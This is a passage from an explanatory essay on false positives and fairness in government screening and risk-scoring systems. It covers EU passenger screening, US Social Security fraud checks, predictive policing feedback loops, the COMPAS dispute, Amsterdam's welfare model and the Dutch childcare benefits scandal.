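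The EU's highest court called the number of false positives in 2018 and 2019 "fairly substantial". *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, gives the court's figure as five in six people flagged. The court held that the system's suitability depended essentially on the human review, which is in effect a second test, and told governments to give reviewers clear and objective criteria. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the court didn't say how many false positives would be too many.

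Several of the court's other limits should also reduce errors. A country may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat. Otherwise it must limit screening to routes, airports or travel patterns for which it has specific indications, and this should raise the base rate. The computer may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have under alert. The court also banned machine learning systems that can change the targeting rules without human review, and it required the rules to take account of evidence in a passenger's favour.

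The directive had let governments keep all passengers' records for five years. The court cut this to six months, except where there is objective evidence that a passenger poses a risk. A confirmed match can count as such evidence, so a reviewer's mistake may cause an innocent passenger's record to be kept longer.

Governments have been slow to comply. Agence Europe, a news service, reported that the Commission spoke of "huge operational challenges" after the ruling and did not intend to take countries to court for the time being. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (March 2025) still found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts". The board also accepted that a small country with few airports might end up screening practically all its flights within the EU, provided it had assessed each one. For such a country, the limit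 may do little to raise the base rate. In a Council of the European Union paper (2025), governments frequently named uneven implementation of the ruling as a problem.

In December 2024, the EU adopted two regulations on the identity and travel details that airlines collect at check-in. The data protection board considers the regulations' criteria for choosing flights within the EU consistent with the ruling. According to the European Commission's *Passenger name record (PNR)*, airlines will send their data through a central EU router, which will take several years to introduce.

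The screening is also spreading. Nandkeolyar (2026) reports in *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland* that agreements to share passenger records with those two countries took effect on 1 December 2026. EU governments are discussing similar checks on ships, long-distance trains and buses, though several prefer to consolidate the present system first.

Some want to use travel data for other purposes, such as migration control. Statewatch describes how British officials used travel data to decide on families' welfare payments. Almost half of the families they first flagged as having emigrated were still living in the UK.

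The Commission is evaluating the directive again. The shares it published for 2018 and 2019 predate the ruling, so they can't show whether the court's limits have reduced wrong matches.

### Telephone claims to US Social Security

In April 2025, the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, began screening every claim made entirely by telephone. It had planned to make these claimants prove their identity online or in person instead. PLANADVISER's *Amid Some Confusion, Social Security Begins Use of New Anti-Fraud Measures* (2025) reports that the agency then let people without access to an online account claim by telephone, but would check their accounts for "patterns and anomalies". Anyone whose account showed an irregularity had to prove their identity in person.

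The check covered more than 110,000 claims and found only two with a high probability of fraud, or about one in 55,000, according to an internal document described by Alms (2025) in *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none*. Fewer than 1% of claims showed any potential for fraud. Some officials had expected to find a great deal of it. Fortune (2025) quotes Aram Moghaddassi, of the Trump administration's cost-cutting office DOGE, as saying that 40% of the calls the agency received came from fraudsters.

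The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts calls and the other counts claims, and the check may have missed some fraud. But the gap between them matters when deciding whether to screen. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be right 87% of the time if 40% of claims were fraudulent, but only about once in 5,500 times if one in 55,000 were.

The agency held telephone claims for three days while it checked them. This slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%, and the internal document called the result a "degradation of public service". Three days for each of 110,000 claims adds up to 330,000 days of waiting, or 165,000 days for each highly suspicious claim. Almost all of that delay fell on applicants the check never flagged, so a count of false positives would not include it.

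The agency considered dropping the check for telephone claims. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that later in May, after the slowdown became public, the agency decided to change the three-day hold.

### The case for screening everyone

Checking only suspects misses offenders whom nobody suspects. In the smuggling example, half the smugglers were not under suspicion. The European Commission makes the same argument for covering every air passenger, and adds that a computer can recognise unusual travel only if it has data on what ordinary passengers do.

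The Commission supports this with cases from national authorities. One Passenger Information Unit noticed suspicious travel by people linked to a company, and investigators then uncovered money laundering by people unknown to the police. In another case, a targeting rule flagged someone who might have been travelling to a terrorist training camp, and the authorities later confirmed that the person belonged to a violent extremist organisation.

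These cases show that profiles can find people whom a list of suspects would miss. They don't show how often, because the Commission doesn't report how many such successes or wrong flags there were. Some of its other cases involve fugitives the police were already looking for. Catching them meant checking every passenger against a list of names, which didn't require guessing who was behaving like a criminal. The evidence is therefore stronger for checking everyone against a watchlist than for profiling everyone.

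Universal screening might also prevent harm by deterring people, which can work even if the flags are inaccurate, as long as offenders believe the check will catch them. Successful deterrence would leave few offenders to find, so the two suspicious telephone claims could mean either that there was little fraud to begin with or that the check had scared fraudsters away. To tell which, the agency would need to compare fraud before and after the check began, including fraud that moved online or to local offices.

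The Commission says that screening air passengers has helped prevent crimes, but it doesn't estimate how many. It also says that staff in the national Passenger Information Units must keep up with criminals who change their routes. So some offenders seem to respond to the risk of detection by travelling differently instead of giving up.

Defenders can also point out that the first step, which puts every passenger through the same comparison, is fairer than letting an officer choose people on a hunch. The targeting rules then select only some passengers. The directive forbids rules based on traits such as race or religion, but the Commission found in 2020 that four countries had failed to write this ban correctly into their laws. Even a rule that mentions none of these traits can fall more heavily on one group if people in that group more often have innocent reasons to pay in cash or book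 late.

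## Why false flags fall more heavily on some groups

Wrong flags can fall more heavily on some groups for two reasons, even when a score ignores race, sex and nationality. First, agencies find more wrongdoing where they look harder, which skews the records behind the score. Second, if the recorded outcome is more common in one group than another, a flag that is equally reliable in both will usually fall on a larger share of the harmless people in the first group.

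### Records of who was watched

A benefit office can train a model only on the fraud it has detected. Suppose it has two groups of 10,000 claimants, and 5% of each group commit fraud. Inspectors randomly check 2,000 people from the first group and 500 from the second, and detect every fraud among those they check. They find 100 frauds in the first group and 25 in the second. If the office then treats everyone it didn't check as honest, its data will show fraud rates of 1% and 0.25%. A model that can distinguish the groups, even indirectly, will rate the first as four times as risky.

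The office could instead train the model only on the people it checked. In this example that gives the right answer, 5% in both groups, because the inspectors chose at random. Real inspectors choose people they suspect. If they require stronger grounds to check someone from the second group, a larger share of the people they check from that group will be guilty, and the model will rate the group as riskier. Missing outcomes can therefore bias a score in either direction, and the office can't tell which from its own files.

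Health surveys can be used to check police records of drug offences against behaviour. Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) combined a national survey of drug use with a simulated population that matched the make-up of Oakland, California, to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

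Lum and Isaac then fed the police records into an algorithm published by PredPol, at the time one of the largest American sellers of software that forecasts where crime will occur. PredPol's founders described it as race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. In the simulation, it would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. Lum's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, a group of human rights statisticians, concludes that the software would have given the police no new information about drug use and sent them back to neighbourhoods they were already over-policing.

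This study was a simulation, and The Markup (2021), a technology news site, notes that it used none of the predictions PredPol made for real police forces. Critics also objected that PredPol didn't forecast drug crime at all. Lum replies in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that drug crime was the only type with a good outside measure, and that any reasonable model trained on these records would have made similar predictions. The comparison also assumes that people commit drug offences near home. That is plausible for possession, which made up about 65% of the recorded incidents, and less so for dealing.

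According to The Markup, PredPol's founders reported similar arrest rates for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts. It can't show that either was fair because, as Lum and Isaac point out, human analysts often work from the same records as the software.

### How a forecast creates its own evidence

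Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers recorded 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The extra incidents went into the next day's data, and the algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain this mathematically with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and go to the matching district, so they learn nothing that day about the other one. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

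If the two districts have the same crime rate, the police never find this out. The share of red balls in the urn settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. When the starting numbers are large, the share stays close to where it began, so an old imbalance in the records becomes permanent. In the Oakland data, one area began with 609 recorded incidents and another, chosen at random, began with 7. The first would therefore start with 99% of the patrols, although it had only 61% of the pair's estimated drug use.

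If the crime rates differ at all, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Ensign and colleagues give the example of districts with rates of 10% and 11%, where the second should get 52% of patrols but ends up with all of them. This can take a very long time. If the two districts start with equal records, the higher-crime district's records have to grow about 30-billion-fold before it gets even 90% of the patrols. The loop runs much faster when crime rates differ more and old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, removing 1% of the records each day. Within 1,000 days, almost all patrols went to one area, which should have received 57%. Where crime rates are close, the more immediate danger is that the old imbalance persists.

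Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can report a crime even where police aren't patrolling. If reports count for half the data and match the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the 11% district 54% of patrols, close to the correct 52%. When it compares the Oakland area with 609 incidents to the one with 7, it gives the first 66% instead of 61%. These errors are much smaller than the runaway result, but this assumes that residents report crime equally readily everywhere. Lum and Isaac note that reporting varies with how much a community trusts the police.

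Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If the police spend 90% of their days in district A and 10% in district B, they should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those in B. When the districts have equal crime, officers find nine times as many crimes in A, but keep the same number from each district. In simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the correct shares. The correction assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues accept that it may fail if that assumption is wrong.

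Scores for individuals can have the same problem. If probation officers visit flagged people more often, they will find more rule breaches among them, which will raise those people's scores next time.

### Heavier policing makes flags less reliable

In these examples, unequal attention makes one group look more dangerous than it is. It can also make the tool worse at distinguishing dangerous people from harmless ones within that group. Pollanen shows this with a tool that checks each person for ten yes-or-no risk markers, such as a past arrest, and flags anyone who has enough of them.

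In his example, 3% of people in each of two groups would be violent, and violent people in both groups are equally likely to have each marker. The only difference is that each marker appears in 35% of harmless people in one group and 15% in the other, because the police watch the first group more closely.

| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
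| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV | 64% | 11% |
| People detained to prevent one offence | 1.6 | 9.1 |

Harmless people in the more policed group are 2.3 times as likely to have any one marker but 13 times as likely to get a flag. The difference grows because a flag requires several markers. If it required only two independent markers, 12.3% of harmless people in the more policed group would have both, compared with 2.3% in the other group, a 5.4-fold difference.

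Pollanen chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. A likelihood ratio of 57 is about ten times what he thinks real tools achieve, so a PPV of 64% is not a realistic expectation for any actual group of defendants. He also assumes that heavier policing adds no markers to the records of people who would be violent. When he instead makes each marker about 10% more common among violent people in the more policed group, the tool flags 72% of them, and the gap in PPV shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold. The gap would shrink further if policing added markers mainly to the records of violent people.

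Pollanen's check against real data is weaker, and he presents it only as an illustration. In the COMPAS records from Broward County, Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate for violence was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). This pattern fits the model, but it would look the same if the extra risk factors came from something other than policing.

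### Why unequal base rates produce unequal errors

Even with perfect records, the errors will be unequal if the two groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the reason in one equation.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool correctly flags N × p × sensitivity of them. The PPV fixes how many wrong flags go with each right one, namely (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the outcome gives

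false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity, the last two terms are equal for both groups. The false positive rate then depends only on the odds of the outcome, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Here is the result for two groups of 1,000 people when PPV and sensitivity are both 60%.

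| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Right flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In both groups, 40% of the flags are wrong. But a harmless member of the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged, because that group has more wrong flags and fewer harmless people.

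An agency can remove this gap only by creating a different one between the groups. To cut the first group's false positive rate to 17% and keep the PPV at 60%, it would have to reduce the sensitivity in that group from 60% to 26%, missing about three-quarters of the people it is looking for there. If it instead equalised the false positive rate at 17% and the sensitivity at 60%, the PPV would be 78% in the first group and 60% in the second, so a flag would be more likely to be correct for someone in the first group.

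Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, so it doesn't depend on where anyone puts the threshold. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

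No method of scoring can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The core of the proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with the outcome and y the average score of people without it. Then

p = p × x + (1 − p) × y, so y = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

Suppose a tool's average risk score in each group equals the group's base rate, which is the share of its members who are actually dangerous. If dangerous people score the same on average in two groups with different base rates, harmless people must score higher on average in the group with the higher base rate. The only exception is a tool that is never wrong, which scores every dangerous person at 100% and every harmless person at 0%. If dangerous people score 60% on average in both groups, harmless people score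 40% on average in a group with a base rate of 50%, and 17% in a group with a base rate of 30%.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to human judgement as well as software. A judge who estimates risks accurately for two groups with different base rates will, on average, give higher estimates to harmless people in one group than to harmless people in the other, or lower estimates to dangerous people in one group than to dangerous people in the other.

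### The dispute over COMPAS

These results appeared during an argument about COMPAS that began in May 2016. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, reported that the tool was biased against Black people. It opened with two arrests in Broward County. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record for minor offences, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. COMPAS rated Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Over the next two years, Borden faced no new charges, while Prater received an eight-year prison sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

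Two cases prove little about a tool used on thousands of people, but ProPublica also analyzed the scores of thousands. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They had two years of follow-up for 7,214 people. They counted a score of 5 or more (medium or high on the COMPAS scale) as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as the outcome. The table is based on their published counts.

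| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of re-arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.6 | 2.2 |

ProPublica's main finding was that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 48% of the white defendants and 28% of the Black defendants as low risk.

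In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (later renamed Equivant), objects that ProPublica's measures ignored the two groups' different base rates. The company judged its tool by positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who were arrested again. This was similar for both groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. ProPublica's own analysis also found that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each race, putting pairs of defendants in the right order 62% to 63% of the time.

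Both sets of figures come from the same table, and Chouldechova's equation connects them. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, similar PPVs make some gap in the error rates unavoidable. If white defendants had kept their own PPV and sensitivity but had the Black defendants' base rate, their false positive rate would have been 38% instead of 23%, which suggests that the base rates account for about two-thirds of the gap. Most of the rest is because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later arrested.

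ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the gap in false positive rates widened to threefold when only the "high" label counted as a flag. It also cites a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same outcome. Chouldechova found a similar difference among people who were not arrested again. Unequal overall base rates explain this difference in scores less directly than they explain the gap in false positive rates. The difference in scores could still reflect other differences between the groups that COMPAS measures and the regression leaves out.

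By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of Black defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants with one. In one of its replies, ProPublica mistakenly inferred the opposite from the higher likelihood ratio for white defendants. A higher score raised the odds of reoffending by less for Black defendants, but their odds started higher. The lower ratio does mean that a higher score carried less information about a Black defendant, as Pollanen's model predicts for a more heavily policed group.

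According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's data also contained an error in how people were selected, which inflated the overall re-arrest rate from 36% to 45%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central comparison still holds. But with the same error rates and a base rate of 36%, the PPV, or the share of all flags that were right, falls from 61% to about 52%.

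Which measure matters more is a moral question. The judge needs the PPV, but a defendant who would stay out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is her chance of getting a flag. Chouldechova calculates that if a flag added ten months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 4.5 extra months on average, and their white counterparts 2.3. If a flag brought help instead of punishment, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

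Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be best to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping the PPVs equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who go on to be arrested, compared with 28% under COMPAS. But with separate thresholds, two people with the same score can get different treatment because of their race, which many people would find at least as unfair as the gap in false positive rates.

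### Equal reliability at predicting arrests

The company's PPV is based on arrests rather than crimes committed, a weakness in its defence that better statistics can't fix. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. She warns that fairness tests may mislead if the chance of getting caught differs between groups.

Suppose that police arrest only people who have really reoffended, and that a flag makes no difference to whether they catch someone. Then

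true PPV = recorded PPV ÷ share of reoffenders whom police arrest

If 40% of flagged people in each of two groups are arrested again, the tool looks equally reliable for both. But if police catch 80% of reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, then 50% of flagged people in the first group reoffended, compared with 80% in the second. The flags were therefore wrong for 50% of those flagged in the more heavily policed group and 20% in the other, a difference that doesn't appear in the arrest data.

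Nobody knows how large this effect is in Broward County. The difference in base rates there could come from behaviour, policing, or both, and the re-arrest data can't separate them. The arithmetic explains why the two false positive rates had to differ given the recorded base rates, but those base rates may be inaccurate.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

The city of Amsterdam tried harder than most agencies to avoid these problems. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were already making that choice, and by the city's figures, more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The Netherlands was also about to face a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*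 (2025), officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

The city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out nationality, sex and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed an investigation, another investigated, and a third made the final decision.

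The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so they contained no outcomes for people whom caseworkers had never suspected. Amsterdam gave its code and aggregate results to investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports, whose audit, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found two further problems. The label "investigation-worthy" depended partly on the opinion of whoever had handled the case. More than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

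The first version of the model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality by three measures and unfair to Dutch people by a fourth.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 33% |

The city decided to equalise the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged (the second row), to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the measure in the fourth row as being more about efficiency than harm to vulnerable groups. But a whole group includes people who deserve a flag, so equalising the second row can leave the groups with different false positive rates. The figures in the table imply that 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing worth investigating. If the model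 had wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group, the city would have counted it as fair, but the false positive rates would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for the others.

The city then ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications and had experts re-examine the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

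To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that merited investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among cases that did not, they did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and wrongdoing in the training data. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

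Other gaps grew. The share of wrong flags now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group whose treatment the city had not checked. Lighthouse Reports calls the first of these trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates it. Chouldechova's equation rules out closing every gap when base rates differ, but it may still be possible to narrow several at once if the model is badly built.

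The people the model would assess had opposed it from the start. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022, it called for the project to end, arguing that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model for nationality could leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, in ways that would be hard to notice.

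In 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that needed an investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

The model probably flagged too many applications because it was trained on data in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If only 7% of real applications were worth investigating, a score of 0.56 would mean a chance of about 9% that the application was one of them. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

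The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate among women would then mean about 18 more wrong flags, and a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The city needed evidence that the model was fair, and a pilot of this size could not provide it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

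De Koning's team wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The Algorithm Register now lists the model as out of use. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff do, although the pilot supported neither claim.

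The people involved drew different lessons. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applications again. De Zwart thinks the aim was wrong and asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher on algorithmic fairness, takes a similar view of fraud detection in general. In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with her university's magazine, Cursor, she argues that governments should address the causes of discrimination instead of adding a technical correction afterwards, and that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

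Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, points out that stopping was also a choice. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers its own test had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias in their decisions but has postponed it several times.

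## What happens to a person after the flag

Agencies often defend their flags by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. For example, caseworkers in Amsterdam reviewed the applications that Smart Check picked out, and OpenAI's reviewers read conversations that its software flags. How much this protects people depends mainly on whether the reviewer has evidence that the computer lacked.

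### Review as a second test

A reviewer is in effect a second test, so her likelihood ratio multiplies the tool's if their errors are independent. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the outcome and a flag has a likelihood ratio of 20, so that 2% of flagged people have the outcome (the PPV). If a reviewer confirms a flag using separate evidence that also has a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds rise to 400:999, which is a PPV of 29%.

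The table shows this for a million people, 1,000 of whom have the outcome. The tool flags 80% of those 1,000 and 4% of everyone else. When the reviewer checks the flags properly, she confirms 80% of the correct ones and 4% of the wrong ones.

| What the reviewer does | Right flags confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms every flag | 800 | 39,960 | 2% |
| Rereads the same record and discards half the flags | 400 | 19,980 | 2% |
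| Checks half the flags properly and confirms the rest | 720 | 20,779 | 3% |
| Checks nine in ten properly and confirms the rest | 656 | 5,435 | 11% |
| Checks every flag properly | 640 | 1,598 | 29% |

The share of flags that staff discard is poor evidence that a review works. The reviewer in the second row discards 20,000 flags, but if the record contains nothing that the tool hasn't already used, she can't tell the right flags from the wrong ones and discards both at the same rate. Officials who review air passengers in the European Union discard more than four in five matches, but nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of their review without also knowing how many real offenders they discard.

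The tool makes 50 wrong flags for every right one, so a reviewer who accepts just one flag in ten unchecked will confirm almost 4,000 flags on harmless people. Proper checking causes errors too, because reviewers clear 160 people whom the tool had correctly flagged.

### How people respond to scores

Researchers rarely observe officials using a risk score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20.

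The county had designed the review well for combining two sources of evidence. The score used 460 facts from child welfare and public benefit records, and nothing from the new report, to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The caseworkers read the new report and the parents' court records, discussed the case, and only then looked at the score. They spent about 12 minutes on each report.

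When the score matched their decision, the caseworkers accepted it without question. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the chance that a child would be removed from home at each score, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. That chance was less than 5% for scores below 9 and only 35% for a score of 20, the highest, so a score at the midpoint did not mean an even chance of removal. About two-thirds of the children who scored 20 would stay at home.

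The teams noticed extreme scores but seldom changed their decisions because of them. When a high or low score contradicted their decision, they usually explained it away, often by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history. They declined to investigate two reports with scores of 19. Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both cases, the team had planned not to investigate but decided to do so after seeing the score, which was 16 in one case and 20 in the other.

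The researchers also found no significant link between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), though the estimate is too rough to rule out a threefold difference in the odds of investigation between the lowest and highest scores. The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were watching.

These caseworkers didn't automatically accept the score. But ignoring it leaves the agency with only the caseworkers' own judgement, which misses many children. Grimon and Mills (2025) calculate in *Better Together?* that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been reported before without anyone investigating.

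A larger experiment found a bigger effect, again at the top of the risk range. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised whether supervisors in Northampton County saw a score for 4,752 referrals. When supervisors saw the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, which suggests that the supervisors were right to respond.

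Judges often overrule risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges, covering 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates were no different from those of judges who didn't see it. In a laboratory study, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence shrank over time.

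These studies offer little support for the common fear that officials will simply obey the computer, though that fear may be more justified for new staff. Cheng's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced workers on a child abuse hotline made decisions closer to the scores than did senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. As those senior colleagues leave, an office may come to rely more on the score.

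Independent evidence also has to be informative. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study of 62 judges, some of whom beat the algorithm when they overruled it while others did worse, though both groups used information that the tool lacked. The judges who beat it were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little.

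In these studies, a trained person looked at each case and could easily reject the score. The reviews in the Netherlands, Michigan and Chicago were much weaker.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. The tax authority's benefits office paid parents in advance and checked their claims later, reclaiming money if it found a problem. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that from 2004 to 2019 the office stopped thousands of families' benefits and ordered them to repay what they had received, sometimes because they had not signed a form. Some had to sell their homes after officials refused to restructure their debts.

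In 2013, the office began using a risk classification model to help choose which applications to check. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre, and whether the applicant was Dutch. Each month, the 100 highest-scoring applications went to officials for a manual check. The most detailed public account is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

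An official could look up the details, phone the parent or ask for documents. The office usually held back the payment and asked the parent for proof. The official couldn't see which indicators had produced the high score. An official who doesn't know why a file was flagged can only search it for anything wrong, and in this system a small mistake could be enough to ruin a family. Hiding the indicators might still make a review more independent, since the official can't simply rely on them to reach the same conclusion.

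The model also predicted whether an application was incorrect, which doesn't necessarily mean dishonest. Flagging a parent who had forgotten a signature could therefore count as correct, even though she had committed no fraud.

The selection was unfair because a non-Dutch applicant got a higher risk score than a Dutch applicant whose application was otherwise identical. The office dropped nationality as an indicator in October 2018, after it stopped improving the predictions. The model never used second nationalities, but staff looked them up during separate investigations of organised fraud. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ruled that using nationality in the model and in the fraud investigations was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

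The model can't have caused most of the scandal, because the repayment demands began nine years before the model was introduced. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected about 8,400 between 2013 and 2019. By December 2021, the government had compensated some 15,000 people, and thousands more were waiting for officials to assess their cases. Even if every flag had been wrong, the model could not account for all of these people.

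Most of the damage came from the rules and how officials enforced them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) traces the harsh enforcement to political campaigns against benefit fraud in the 1980s and 1990s. The data protection authority adds that the benefits office focused more on fraud from 2011, and still more after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. If the office had reclaimed only what a family had wrongly received, a needless check would usually have meant paperwork and a late payment. The model gave officials a way to choose whom to expose to these rules, and it was more likely to select non-Dutch parents.

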